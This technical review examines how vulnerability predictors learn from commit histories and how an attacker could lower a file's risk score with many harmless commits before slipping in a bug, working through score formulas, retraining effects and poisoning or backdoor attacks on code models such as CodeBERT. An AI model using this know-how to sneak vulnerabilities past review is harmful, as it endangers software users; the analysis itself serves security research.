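# Poisoning vulnerability predictors with clean commits, and how the robustness of such models is tested

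## How a vulnerability predictor learns from a project's history

A vulnerability predictor is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a piece of code is to contain a security vulnerability, or a code change is to introduce one. Reviewers don't have time to inspect all the code, so a team can use the model's risk scores to decide what to inspect first. The model learns from the project's past changes, using whether each one was later found to have introduced a vulnerability.

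Outsiders write part of an open-source project's history. Before adding a bug to a component (a file, directory or module), an attacker could in principle submit a series of harmless changes to it so that a vulnerability predictor learns to rate it as safe. No one appears to have published an experiment that tests this. The evidence on whether it would work therefore comes from how these predictors get their training data and from attacks on related kinds of model.

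### Commits, review and what a predictor scores

Version control systems such as Git record a project's history as a series of commits. Each commit is a set of edits to one or more files, together with an author, date and message. Git displays the edits only as added and deleted lines, so a changed line appears as one deletion and one addition.

In most large projects, other developers review a change before it enters the main repository. *Predicting Likely-Vulnerable Code Changes* (Yim, 2024) describes a typical example, the Android Open Source Project, which is the public code base from which phone makers build their versions of Android. A developer uploads a change to a review service. Reviewers score it, with +2 approving the change and −2 blocking it, and the developer may upload several revised versions before it merges. A model can use records of this process as input, such as the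 number of revisions or the name of the person who approved the change.

Vulnerability predictors score different units of code. Most of the studies tabulated in *Just-in-Time Software Vulnerability Detection* (Lomio, Iannone and colleagues, 2022) work on whole files or compiled binaries, for example in Firefox or Windows Vista. A developer who gets a list of suspicious files still has to find the flaw and the person who understands the last edits. Other models score single functions. A third group, called just-in-time predictors, scores changes when someone submits them, while the author still remembers the edit. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) defines this kind of prediction as a function *f* over a commit *c* and its accompanying information *I(c)* (the edits, the message, data about the author), with *f(I(c))*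 = 1 if the commit is vulnerable and 0 if it is safe. In practice the model usually computes a score, and a threshold turns it into a yes or no. Reviewers who have time for only a few commits can also use the score to rank them.

*VCCFinder* (Perl, Dechand and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known early model of this last kind. The team collected 170,860 commits from 66 C and C++ projects and traced 640 of them to published vulnerabilities. The vulnerability-introducing commits added more lines than the rest (306 on average, against 72) and touched code with more past changes and more past authors. Their authors had written 5% of the project's commits on average, against 15% for other commits' authors.

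VCCFinder turns all such facts into tokens. A word in the edited code is a token, and so is a numerical value once the program has sorted it into a bin, for instance "this author wrote 0% of the project so far". The classifier, a linear support vector machine, learns a weight *w* for each token *s* and adds up the weights of the tokens present in commit *x*:

$$f(x)=\sum_{s} w_s\, b(x,s)$$

where *b(x,s)* is 1 if the commit contains the token and 0 if not. With invented weights, a newcomer's commit might get 0.8 for "no earlier contributions" and 0.5 for a `goto` in the code, 1.3 in all. The same code from an established author, whose token might carry a weight of −0.2, would get 0.3. The first of these tokens is a history feature, meaning an input that the model computes from past commits, bugs or reviews and not from the code in front of it. History features already did real work in 2015: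 among the reasons why VCCFinder flagged a commit that put a buffer overflow into a Linux network driver were that the file changed often and that the author had contributed little to the kernel.

Perl and colleagues trained VCCFinder on commits up to the end of 2010 and tested it on commits from 2011 to 2014. They set its threshold so that it found as many vulnerability-introducing commits as Flawfinder, a scanner that looks for risky code patterns. Each tool found 53 of the 219 in the test period. Flawfinder raised 5,460 false alarms, and VCCFinder raised 36.

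### From a published vulnerability to a label

Training such a model requires labeled commits, but nobody knows the right label when a commit is made. If the reviewers had seen a vulnerability, they would not have merged the commit. Researchers therefore work backwards from vulnerabilities discovered later.

Researchers usually start from an entry in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. They then look for the commit that fixed the vulnerability, which some CVE entries link to directly and some commit messages identify by CVE number. Perl and colleagues used both routes and found fixes for 718 vulnerabilities. From the fix, researchers trace back to the commit that introduced the vulnerability, normally with a variant of SZZ, a method published by Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller in 2005. They label every commit that the tracing does not reach as "clean".

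SZZ uses `git blame`, a Git command that shows which commit last changed each line of a file. The idea is that if a fix removes a line, that line was probably part of the problem, and the commit that last changed it probably introduced the problem. Suppose a fix deletes four lines, and `git blame` traces three of them to commit A and one to commit B. VCCFinder labels only the commit with the most blamed lines as vulnerability-introducing, so A gets that label and B counts as clean. Lomio and colleagues label both commits as vulnerability-introducing.

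Many security fixes only insert a missing check, so there is no deleted line to trace. Perl and colleagues instead trace the lines just before and after the inserted block. Yim's script traces the next real line of code after the block, since programmers tend to put a check right before the variable it protects. Lomio and colleagues assume that the file was vulnerable from the start and label the commit that created it. These three methods can therefore label three different commits for the same fix.

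Perl and colleagues checked 96 of their traced commits by hand and found three errors (3.1%), all in very large commits. This probably understates the error rate, because the team was checking its own method and teams differ in what they accept as correct. Yim's manual checks, for example, supported a weaker claim, that the traced changes at least touch lines near where the vulnerability was introduced. Later work gives several reasons to doubt the tracing's accuracy.

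- The deleted line may be innocent. *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (2026) gives the example of a heap overflow in ksmbd, the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. The fix removes an `if` statement that did not cause the overflow, so SZZ lands on the wrong commit.
- The fix and the introducing commit may share no lines at all, a case in which SZZ often fails, according to earlier research that *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025) reviews.
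- The last person to touch a line may only have edited code that was already vulnerable. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One Strategy Does Not Fit All*, ran two versions of SZZ on the fix for one OpenSSL vulnerability, CVE-2024-4741. The version that stops at the previous revision blamed one commit, and the version that keeps following the code further back blamed another.

The earlier step, finding the fixes, is no more reliable. Tran and colleagues ran three automatic methods on OpenSSL. Two of them used the same input but had only 16 fixing commits in common, with 113 unique to one and 145 unique to the other. The third, which searches commit messages for security-related wording, returned 1,086 commits, 951 of them in neither of the other lists. The choice of methods affects how well the trained models perform. Across 28 datasets built from OpenSSL and the Linux kernel, Tran and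 colleagues found that fixes labelled by hand, combined with the SZZ version made for vulnerabilities, were the most reliable basis for classifying and ranking commits. This combination significantly beat 11 of the 15 alternatives.

People who build models that score functions often skip the tracing and label the old version of every function that a fixing commit edits as vulnerable. Some of these labels are wrong, because developers often make unrelated changes in the same commit. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANVUL*, describe a commit in the ThingsBoard project that repairs a cross-site scripting flaw and also adds a test, removes unused imports and corrects licence text. They estimate that 40% to 75% of the labels in existing datasets of this kind are wrong. They sorted 136 of the irrelevant edits by hand and found that about four in five were ordinary bug fixes or changes to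 tests.

Researchers are still improving how commits are traced. *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2026) lists SZZ variants that ignore refactoring (edits that only reorganise code) or use neural networks to judge which deleted lines matter. *MAS-SZZ* (2026) uses a group of language-model agents, which first summarise the root cause from the CVE text and then search the history for its origin. It reports a gain of up to 65.22% over the best earlier SZZ method in F1-score, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A gap that large suggests that the older labels, on which most published predictors were trained, contain many errors.

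### What the label "clean" means

Every method so far starts from a vulnerability that someone found, reported and fixed. A bug that nobody has found has no CVE entry and hence no fixing commit to trace from, so even with better tracing, the commit that introduced it stays among the remaining commits labelled "clean".

Perl and colleagues called their leftover commits "unclassified" because they could not be sure the commits were free of vulnerabilities, but they still trained their classifier to treat them as not vulnerable. Nguyen and colleagues write that they "could only assume" that their leftover commits introduce no vulnerability, because no testing or labelling is perfect. Leftover commits make up more than 90% of all commits in the histories of FFmpeg (a video library) and the Linux kernel.

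VCCFinder found one such case when it flagged an FFmpeg commit with no CVE attached, which the labels would count as a false alarm. The team inspected the code and found that it used a number from a media file as an array index without checking its size, so a malicious video could overwrite memory. The FFmpeg developers had fixed the flaw before any release, so it never got a CVE entry. *CompVPD* (2023) also found a fix outside the CVE records. It scanned the 500 most recent commits in each of five Java projects for security fixes and picked out 54 candidates. Manual inspection showed that 20 of these repaired a vulnerability, including at least one with no CVE number. A pipeline that starts from CVE entries would never trace such a fix back to the commit that introduced the flaw. General bug prediction has the same limitation, as *IRJIT* (2022) acknowledges that SZZ finds only defects important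 enough for someone to report and fix.

When a bug is eventually found, the wrong label can be corrected, but this can take years. Yim measured the time between the Android release that introduced a vulnerability and the release that fixed it, using all Android security bulletins from August 2015 to December 2023. For most Android versions, the delay peaks between 1,000 and 1,300 days, and some bugs took more than four years. The measurement leaves out the time between a change's submission and its release, which Yim puts at roughly half a year on average. The newest versions show delays under two years, but they had been out for less than two years, so longer delays could not yet appear in the data.

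These durations are somewhat uncertain because a fix can be traced back to several commits, and the bug's age depends on which one a study picks. *An Empirical Study on Android-related Vulnerabilities* (2017) therefore gives each vulnerability a minimum lifetime, counted from the most recent blamed commit, and a maximum, counted from the oldest. Still, the delays are on the scale of years. If a model is retrained every month and keeps its old data, a bug with a delay of 1,100 days would be used as an example of clean code about 36 times before its label changed.

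### Yim's framework for Android

Yim, an engineer at Google, designed the Vulnerability Prevention framework as a review bot. This published system combines all the parts of a predictor and relies heavily on history features. When a developer uploads a change, the bot collects data about it and passes them to a classifier. If the classifier labels the change as likely to be vulnerable, the bot posts a warning and can add a security reviewer, who must then approve the change. The design goals were to catch more than 75% of vulnerability-introducing changes, to have more than 90% of warnings be correct, and to run without special hardware.

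To produce the labels with the pipeline above, Yim took CVE entries from the Android security bulletins, found the fixes through the linked bug reports, traced them back with a script and checked the results by hand. The evaluation uses one project, `frameworks/av`, which handles audio and video. It has an unusually rich record of vulnerabilities because security teams had tested it intensively with fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input to make it fail.

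The classifier gets more than 30 features in eight groups:

| Feature group | What it records | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Human profile | Email domains of author and reviewers, ranked from 1 (google.com) to 5 (such as gmail.com) | Accounts |
| Change complexity | Lines added and deleted | The change |
| Patch set complexity | Number and size of the revisions during review | The change's own review |
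| Review pattern | Time from upload to merge, weekday and hour, whether the author approved the change alone | The change's own review |
| Human history | How often the author and reviewers were involved in vulnerability-introducing and in other changes | Project history |
| Vulnerability history | The same kind of record for the edited files, their directories and files of the same name | Project history |
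| Process tracking | Month-to-month trends in code volume and in the numbers of fixing and introducing changes | Project history |
| Text mining | Shares of arithmetic, comparison, loop, memory-access and other symbols in the added lines | The change |

For poisoning through clean commits, the human history and vulnerability history groups matter most. In both, clean changes count in favour of a person or file, and changes that introduce vulnerabilities count against them. Yim's definition of a "likely normal" change includes any change not yet known to have introduced a vulnerability. A commit with an undiscovered vulnerability therefore improves the record of its author and the files it touched, just as a harmless commit would.

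Yim compared six common classifiers and chose a random forest, which combines the predictions of multiple decision trees. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the training data and classifies a change using a series of simple questions about its features. Yim first tested the forest with 12-fold validation, which splits all the changes into twelve parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other eleven. The forest found 352 of the 585 vulnerability-introducing changes and wrongly flagged 62 of the 7,453 others. That is a recall (the share of vulnerable changes found) of 60% and a precision (the share of warnings that are right) of 85%.

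The second test imitates real use over about six years. Each month, a model trained on data from before that month scores the month's new changes. Recall rises to 79.7% and precision to 98.2%, which the headline claim rounds to about 80% and 98%. Recall varies a lot from month to month, with a standard deviation of 0.249. Yim attributes the improvement to recency, since a file that has just received a vulnerable change is likely to receive another if the same people continue the same work. The monthly model can use this pattern, whereas 12-fold validation shuffles the order of events. Yim also reports a false positive rate of about 1.7%, which seems to be one minus the product of recall and precision for normal changes (1 − 0.998 × 0.985). The false positive rate is usually defined as the share of normal changes that the model wrongly flags, which is 0.2% here.

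The monthly test assumes, as Yim acknowledges, that everyone knows a change introduces a vulnerability as soon as it merges. A change that merged in March thus enters April's training data with the correct label, even if someone found the bug three years later. Yim calls it more realistic to treat a change as vulnerable only once its fix has merged, and notes that the assumption would require testing that finds new vulnerabilities within half a month on average. Half a month is far shorter than the 1,000 to 1,300 days given in the same paper.

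It also falls on the features that Yim credits for the improvement. The information that a file received a vulnerable change last month is valuable, but a real deployment would mostly not have it yet. One should therefore read 80% recall as what the framework could do with near-perfect security testing behind it. Yim gives no figures for labels that arrive only with the fix, so the size of the loss is unknown. (Other change-level models have done far worse when researchers tested them on complete commit histories.)

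### Poisoning, backdoors and evasion

Research on attacks against machine-learning models has a settled vocabulary, most of which carries over to code.

*Data poisoning* means changing a model's training data so that the model makes the errors an attacker wants. For example, an attacker adds vulnerable functions labeled "safe" to a public dataset, and a detector trained on it then misses that type of flaw.

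A *backdoor* is a narrower result of poisoning, in which the model behaves normally except when its input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, a detector might find buffer overflows reliably but label any function that contains one particular unused variable as safe.

In *clean-label poisoning*, every example the attacker adds has a correct label, so an audit of the labels finds nothing wrong. For example, a contributor might send a long run of harmless commits to one directory, hoping that the model will learn to rate later changes there as less risky.

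*Evasion* changes the input to a trained model without changing its training data. For example, an author might rename variables in a vulnerable function until the detector no longer flags it.

When a predictor uses history features, a harmless commit to a directory can serve as both poisoning and evasion. The commit becomes a training example at the next retraining, and it also changes the tally that the model uses to assess the next change to that directory, even without retraining. The term "clean-label" applies only to the harmless commits, whose labels are true. If nobody notices the bug that a later commit introduces, the pipeline will label that commit clean too, which is false even though the attacker didn't alter the label.

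Yim's paper opens with attackers who submit innocent-looking changes to widely used projects. Yim leaves roles such as "committer" out of the features because attackers can exploit trusted roles. In the Android data, however, most people whose changes introduced vulnerabilities were not malicious outsiders, and Yim suspects that review gets laxer when author and reviewer are both trusted insiders. The model still uses the tallies for people and files, and a patient contributor can build up a good record in them without holding any role.

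## How clean commits can lower a component's risk score

Poisoning by clean commits means submitting real, harmless and correctly labelled commits to a project to affect the risk score of a later commit. The commits go through ordinary review and merge, so the attacker never tampers with the repository or with anyone's dataset. None of them introduces a vulnerability, so the label "clean" is true. The attack differs from ordinary maintenance only in its purpose, which the repository doesn't record.

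The later commit that contains the bug is not part of the poison. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, distinguishes untargeted poisoning, which makes a model worse overall, from targeted poisoning, which causes errors on particular cases. Poisoning by clean commits is targeted. The attacker wants a low risk score for one change to one component and gains nothing if the predictor fails elsewhere, since a team would probably investigate a predictor that suddenly missed everything.

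### Where clean commits fit among known attacks

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who adds an innocuous-looking, properly labelled image to a face recognition system's training set and so controls how the system identifies one chosen person. The attacker doesn't need to control the labels, so they could leave the image on the web for a data-collection bot to pick up. Similarly, an attacker who gets a commit merged doesn't need to label it, because the labelling pipeline collects it and marks it clean.

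Poisoning with clean commits only partly resembles a clean-label attack. *SAGE* defines clean-label attacks as those that perturb an example's features and leave its label alone. One such attack optimises the poison until it coincides with the target in the model's feature space. An attacker has much less freedom with commits, because a commit must compile and get past a reviewer, and the attacker can't shift a file's age or its number of past authors by a small computed amount.

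*A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) makes the related point that a sample with a clean label is not necessarily a clean sample. Of the clean-label attacks it covers, only the re-ordering attack leaves the training examples unmodified. Clean commits are close to that case because they contain nothing disguised. The survey also proposes that a clean sample must not use feature information taken from the target. A contributor meets this condition by doing a lot of harmless work in one directory, but breaks it by making each commit resemble the planned target commit in size and type of edit, even if every commit is useful.

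It is less obvious whether "poisoning" is even the right word. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, wrote the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy classifies attacks partly by the stage of the model's life cycle at which they happen, and for predictive models it treats evasion and poisoning as separate classes. This works for images, where the training set and the picture under test are different things. A project's history is both training data and input, so a clean commit can lower a later risk score in two ways:

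- The history route leaves the trained model as it is and changes the history features that it receives with the next change. Strictly speaking, this belongs with evasion, although the attacker edits the project's past and not the code under examination.
- The retraining route changes the model, because the next version learns from the commits as clean examples and gives lower scores to changes that resemble them. This is poisoning in the proper sense.

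Clean commits could influence some predictors only through retraining, because those predictors use no history features. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight models, and three of them are of this kind. CodeJIT uses the edits, DeepJIT uses the edits and the commit message, and LAPredict uses only the number of added lines.

Without an experiment on either route, one can only estimate the effect by working through the formulas and training procedures that researchers have published.

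### The record of a file

The clearest formula comes from Yim's framework for Android. For each file it computes a record from past changes:

$$h = C - 3V$$

Here *C* is the number of changes to the file that are labelled clean, and *V* is the number of changes known to have introduced a vulnerability. Unlike a higher risk score, a higher *h* means a safer record.

Suppose a file has had 30 clean changes and 12 that introduced vulnerabilities. A contributor then makes 18 clean changes, and then one with a hidden bug.

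| Event | *C* | *V* | Record *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the contributor arrives | 30 | 12 | −6 |
| After 18 more clean commits | 48 | 12 | +12 |
| After the commit with the hidden bug | 49 | 12 | +13 |
| After someone finds the bug and traces it | 48 | 13 | +9 |

The 18 commits turn a bad record into a good one without removing any of the 12 known problems. While the bug stays hidden, the commit that introduced it counts as +1, like any harmless commit. Once someone traces the bug, that commit counts as −3 instead, but the file still has a much better record than it had at the start.

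Three harmless commits cancel out one that introduced a vulnerability, however serious. The formula also gives a corrected log message the same +1 as a careful rewrite of a parser. A clean commit that touches forty files adds a point to each. The sum has no upper limit, so the hundredth clean commit counts as much as the first, unless the team adds a cap or gives old commits less weight.

A change may touch several files, so Yim's classifier receives the highest, lowest and average of their records. If the buggy change touches the file above, at +12, and another file at −9, these three features are 12, −9 and 1.5. The average was the most useful history feature in Yim's tests, and none of the other five file-based ones could identify a single vulnerability-introducing change by itself. An attacker who improves the record of only one of the two files therefore improves the average by only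 half as much.

Three more features describe the file's neighbourhood. A change gets −2 points for every file in the same directory, or with the same name elsewhere, that has a vulnerability-introducing change in its past. It gets +1 for every file in the directory with a clean change, and the program divides by the points from the clean files. On the most natural reading, a directory with two bad files and four clean ones scores −4/4 = −1, and clean commits to four more files would raise that to −4/8 = −0.5. More commits to the same files would not change the score, because the feature counts files. Unlike the score for a file's own record, this score can't rise above zero while the old vulnerabilities remain in the data.

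A better record doesn't guarantee a lower risk score. Yim's random forest has no built-in rule that a higher record is safer. Each tree learns cut-off points from the data, such as an average record of 3, and a record that rises from −6 to +2 stays below that cut-off. A higher record may even raise the score. Yim found that changes to previously untouched files consistently introduced vulnerabilities in the data he analysed. An untouched file has a record of 0, so some trees may have learned to treat records near 0 as dangerous, even though 0 is better than −6.

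Yim's tests indicate roughly how much the classifier depends on these features. In the shuffled twelve-part test, the random forest found 352 of the 585 vulnerability-introducing changes with all features, 315 with only the file-based history features, and 187 without any file or author history. An attacker therefore has considerable scope to influence the classifier through these features, though probably less than the figures suggest. The shuffled test gave the model information about later vulnerabilities when it classified earlier changes, which Yim says partly explains why the file history did so well.

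### The records of authors and reviewers

One might expect a patient contributor to benefit mainly from a growing personal reputation. In Yim's framework this is mostly not the case. An author receives 2 points for each clean change and −3 for each one that introduced a vulnerability. The program doesn't add these up, as it does for files. It divides the bug points by the clean points. Ignoring the minus sign, the author feature is

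$$a = \frac{3V}{2C}$$

where *C* and *V* now count the author's own changes. An author with 5 clean changes and no known bug has *a* = 0. After 50 or 500 more clean changes, *a* is still 0. Volume adds nothing, because the author already has the best possible value. The exception is the very first clean change, since for a newcomer the formula divides zero by zero, and Yim doesn't specify what value the program uses then.

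The number of clean changes begins to matter once a bug is found. An author with 5 other clean changes goes to 3/10 = 0.3 when someone traces the first bug to them, while an author with 40 goes to 3/80, or about 0.04. A long clean record would therefore do little to hide a first bug, but it would reduce the effect of its discovery, which could help the same account hide a second one.

Clean commits also improve the records of the reviewers who approve them. A reviewer gets 1 point for each clean change they approve and −2 for each change that introduces a vulnerability, and their ratio is the penalty points divided by the positive points. A reviewer who has approved one vulnerable change and 10 clean ones has a ratio of 2/10 = 0.2. Approving 30 more clean commits lowers it to 2/40 = 0.05. The classifier receives the highest, lowest and average ratio among a change's reviewers, so even a contributor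 with a spotless record could improve the inputs for a later change if the same reviewer approves it.

Author and reviewer history seems to matter little to Yim's classifier. When he removed it, the forest found 350 of the 585 vulnerability-introducing changes, two fewer than before. The file records apparently contain most of the same information. Other models measure authors in ways that favor those with more commits. VCCFinder uses the author's share of all the project's commits, so each additional commit makes a newcomer fit the profile it associates with vulnerabilities less closely.

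Yim also proposes that open-source projects share data on contributors' credibility, partly to combat fake accounts. This would help against accounts with no history anywhere, but it would also let an account's clean commits to a lenient project count in its favour at a stricter one.

### Changing the model itself

The retraining route is easiest to see in a single decision tree. The tree's tests sort the training commits into final groups, called leaves. A new commit's risk score is the share of vulnerability-introducing training commits in the leaf it reaches.

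Suppose a leaf contains 20 training commits, 6 of which introduced a vulnerability. A new commit that lands there gets a risk score of 6/20 = 30%. If 20 clean commits join the leaf before the next training run, the score becomes 6/40 = 15%. A team that sends everything above 20% to a security reviewer would have sent the new commit before and would not do so now. In general, if a leaf has *N* commits, *v* of them vulnerability-introducing, and the threshold is *t*, the number *n* of clean commits needed to bring the score below the threshold is

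$$n > \frac{v}{t} - N$$

For this leaf the right-hand side is 6/0.2 − 20 = 10, so 11 clean commits would be enough. A leaf with the same 30% share but ten times as many commits would need 101.

The calculation assumes that the tree keeps its shape and only the counts change. In practice, training builds a new tree, and the algorithm searches for any question that separates clean from vulnerable commits. If the 20 added commits are all tiny and the 20 old ones are all larger, a question about size will split the leaf into a new group with 0% vulnerable commits and the old group with 30%. A later commit of normal size lands in the old group and still gets 30%. Clean commits therefore lower the later commit's score only if they resemble it in the features the algorithm could use to separate them. A long series of spelling corrections, for example, would probably lead the model to give low scores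 to spelling corrections.

A forest makes the result even harder to predict. *VulDigger* (Yang, Li and Yu, 2017), a change-level predictor for Firefox, averaged the results of 100 trees, each trained on its own sample. Suppose all 100 trees first give the later commit 30%. After retraining, 40 of them give it 15%, while the other 60 group the commits differently and stay at 30%. The average is 24%, still above the 20% threshold. At least 67 trees would have to drop to 15% to bring the average below 20%. Real trees would not fall into two such neat groups, and some might give a higher score, because new splits anywhere in a tree can send the later commit to a different leaf.

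The history route can also make some clean commits less useful as training data. If the pipeline stores each commit with its feature values at the time, the 18 clean commits from the file example enter the training set with records from −6 to +11. The later commit has a record of +12. Some of the early clean commits may therefore fall in leaves that the later commit never reaches, so they lower the scores of changes the attacker doesn't intend to make.

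In Yim's design, the two routes may take effect at the same time. The file and author tallies come from the training dataset, and the model retrains every month. If the tallies don't update between retrainings, a clean commit has no effect until the next retraining, when it changes both the tally and the model. How long the change to the model lasts depends on how far back the training data go. Yim's introduction describes monthly retraining on the previous month's data, while the evaluation section describes training on the data available before the month begins. With a one-month window, a contributor would have to place all the clean examples in one month and act in the next. If the model trained on the full history instead, the examples would remain but make up a smaller share of the data.

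Several ordinary decisions about training data affect this route more than the choice of classifier does.

An attacker can poison a model with ordinary clean commits only if its training set includes such commits. Nguyen and colleagues point out that earlier studies often trained only on commits that introduced vulnerabilities and commits that fixed them, with the fixes standing in for safe code. CodeJIT's dataset, for example, has 8,975 vulnerability-introducing commits and 11,299 fixes. A harmless feature or cleanup never enters such a dataset, so the only clean commit that could poison it is a genuine security fix. But Tran and colleagues' datasets include all the remaining commits, so harmless ones enter automatically.

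The effect of extra clean commits also depends on whether the model scores files or changes. In *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics as Indicators of Software Vulnerabilities*, Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2009) trained models on files in Firefox and the Red Hat Linux kernel. Each training example is a file, so twenty extra commits to a file change its feature values but add no examples. The leaf calculation therefore applies to models that score changes. An attacker who wanted more clean examples in a file-level model would have to add whole files.

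Balancing the training data can also limit the effect of added clean commits. Fewer than 1.4% of the files in that study were vulnerable, so the team under-sampled, discarding randomly chosen neutral files until both groups were the same size. If a change-level model with 100 vulnerability-introducing and 1,900 clean commits did the same, it would keep about one clean commit in 19. Adding another 1,900 clean commits across the project would change almost nothing, because the model would keep one in 38 and still train on 100 of each kind. Adding twenty clean commits to one leaf would have some effect, but the model would keep only about one of them on average.

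Without balancing, adding clean commits in bulk is no more promising in a large project. The Linux training set of Nguyen and colleagues has 800,426 commits, of which 3,461 (about 0.43%) introduced a vulnerability. Another 1,000 clean commits would leave that percentage unchanged to two decimal places. Any effect from retraining on them must come from a small region of the data where they can outnumber the few vulnerability-introducing commits.

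### When more commits raise the risk score

So far, clean commits have either lowered the risk score or left it unchanged. For many predictors they would raise it, because churn, the amount a piece of code has changed in the past, is one of the oldest warning signs in this field.

Shin and colleagues reasoned that each change brings a new risk, and predicted that vulnerable files would have more commits than neutral ones. The data from both projects supported this. For one group of Firefox releases, a model that used only the number of commits to each file found 86% of the vulnerable files and wrongly flagged 23% of the neutral ones. The team had set a target of finding more than 70% of vulnerable files while wrongly flagging less than 25% of neutral ones, and this single feature met the target in all 80 test runs. Combining it with other features gave no noticeable improvement over the best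 single features.

Their model was a logistic regression on the logarithm of the feature. With an invented weight of 1, the odds that a file is vulnerable are proportional to its number of commits. Suppose the file from the earlier example, which has 42 commits, has a risk score of 15%. The 18 clean commits that raised Yim's record from −6 to +12 bring the file to 60 commits, which multiplies the odds by 60/42 = 1.43 and raises its risk score to about 20%.

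Yim's formula separates clean commits from vulnerability-introducing ones, while a churn count adds them together. Harmless commits don't make a file more vulnerable, but files that change a lot tend to have had more vulnerabilities in the past, and the model can't distinguish those changes from ones made for a different reason.

Most models that score changes use several history features. One contributor's run of clean commits to a single file would affect these features roughly as follows.

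| History feature | Effect of the clean commits | Expected effect on the risk score |
|---|---|---|
| File record in Yim's formula | Rises | Lower |
| Number of past changes to the file (Shin and colleagues, Yang and colleagues) | Rises | Higher |
| Total lines changed in the file (Shin and colleagues) | Rises | Higher |
| Number of developers who have changed the file (Shin and colleagues, Yang and colleagues) | Rises by one if the contributor is new to it | Higher |
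| Time since the last change (Yang and colleagues) | Shrinks | Higher |
| The contributor's experience (Yang and colleagues) | Rises | Lower |

The last column gives the direction the researchers expected when they chose each feature, which a trained model may not follow. Yang and colleagues, for example, included experience because earlier work suggested that newcomers introduce more defects. In their Firefox data, though, developers who introduced vulnerabilities had about as much experience as other developers. The researchers suspect that experienced developers may lack security expertise just as newcomers do. If the same is true elsewhere, a contributor who builds up experience to lower a score will gain little from it, while the churn features will shift toward higher risk.

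If a model uses both kinds of feature, the direction of the total effect depends on weights that an outsider usually can't see. An attacker who knows only that a project uses a vulnerability predictor therefore can't tell whether twenty harmless commits will lower or raise the target file's risk score. This seems to be the most serious weakness of the history route. It matters less for the retraining route, where the examples count as clean regardless of the churn features, although more churn can still move the later commit into a leaf with a higher share of vulnerable examples.

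### Three hard cases

Suppose a developer spends two months refactoring a neglected directory in 18 commits, none of which introduces a bug. The record goes from −6 to +12, exactly as in the attack. By the definition this isn't poisoning, because the developer wasn't trying to influence a later score. But the predictor receives the same numbers in both cases, so no test on the commits alone can reliably distinguish them.

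The lower score may be accurate after the refactoring. Yim observes that some very large changes consist of repetitive or mechanical edits, such as pattern-based refactoring, and are less prone to oversights than intricate ones. A clean record is some evidence about the people and code that produced it, but if someone made the commits to influence the predictor, the record mostly shows how much harmless work that person was willing to do.

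Refactoring commits can also be labelled incorrectly, because the tracing sometimes blames a harmless commit for a flaw that was already there. Yang and colleagues found a likely example in VCCFinder's data, where the blamed commit in the LXC project may only have tidied up the vulnerable code. They tell `git blame` to ignore whitespace for this reason, but a refactoring that also reorders or renames things can still be blamed. Each wrongly blamed commit counts as −3 instead of +1. An attacker who does a lot of harmless work in a file full of old bugs runs the same risk, so the files with the most old bugs are the least reliable places to build a better record, even though it would be worth the most there.

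Bots that reformat code or update version numbers can produce hundreds of harmless commits. Commit volume in general is also growing very fast. Tran and colleagues cite GitHub figures of one billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by early April 2026, and they attribute the growth to AI coding agents. A bot's commits count as poisoning only if somebody runs the bot to influence a risk score. Even without an attacker, though, they can inflate the clean record of every file they touch, and a project could distort its own predictor this way.

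Whether these commits have any effect depends on filtering. Nguyen and colleagues removed merge commits, commits that changed only whitespace or comments, and commits that touched no C or C++ file, so a formatting bot would contribute no training examples. Tran and colleagues filtered out changes unrelated to the main development work, such as merge commits and blank commits. Removing such commits from the training examples prevents them from influencing the model through retraining, but they can still affect scores through the component's history unless the program also leaves them out when it counts past changes. A bot that renames variables would pass all of these filters.

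The attacker's clean commits prepare for a harmless-looking commit that hides a bug, which the pipeline mislabels as clean. The simplest form of the attack has only one such buggy commit.

The attack becomes harder to classify when the attacker plants several bugs over time. Each early bug then adds a point to the file's record and enters the training set as an example of safe code. This is worse for the predictor than a clean example in the same place, because the model learns directly that this kind of bug is harmless. The effect resembles label-flipping, in which an attacker changes the labels of training examples, but here nobody has changed a label. Auditors would discover the problem only by finding the bug.

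In the Linux kernel, as in Android, such an example can remain in the data for years. Tran and colleagues measured how long vulnerabilities there lasted between the commit that introduced them and the fix:

| Time until the fix | Share of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Under a week | 0.25% |
| A week to a month | 2.51% |
| A month to a year | 29.20% |
| One to five years | 40.27% |
| More than five years | 27.77% |

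About 68% of the vulnerabilities lasted more than a year. With monthly retraining, 97% would have served as examples of clean code at least once. These figures cover only vulnerabilities that someone eventually found and fixed, and whose fix includes a reference to the commit that introduced them.

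## What poisoning experiments have shown

Researchers have poisoned models that classify code, write code, or predict security problems from public records. These experiments all differ from the clean-commit attack, usually because the attacker can do things that a contributor can't. They still show which of the attacker's powers the results depend on.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts poisoning attacks by whether the attacker changes only the labels, only the inputs, or both. Most backdoor attacks change both, as do the best-known attacks on models that classify code. That makes these attacks on code models the least like poisoning with clean commits, where the attacker can't set any label.

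### Triggers and false labels

*Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack called CodePoisoner and tested it on three tasks. One was to classify C functions as defective or not, using 21,854 training functions from two open-source projects. The target models were TextCNN, a small neural network trained from scratch, and CodeBERT, a larger network already trained on a lot of code. The attacker knows nothing about the target model's design and controls less than 3% of the training data. In the main experiments the attacker controlled 2%, or about 437 functions in the defect task.

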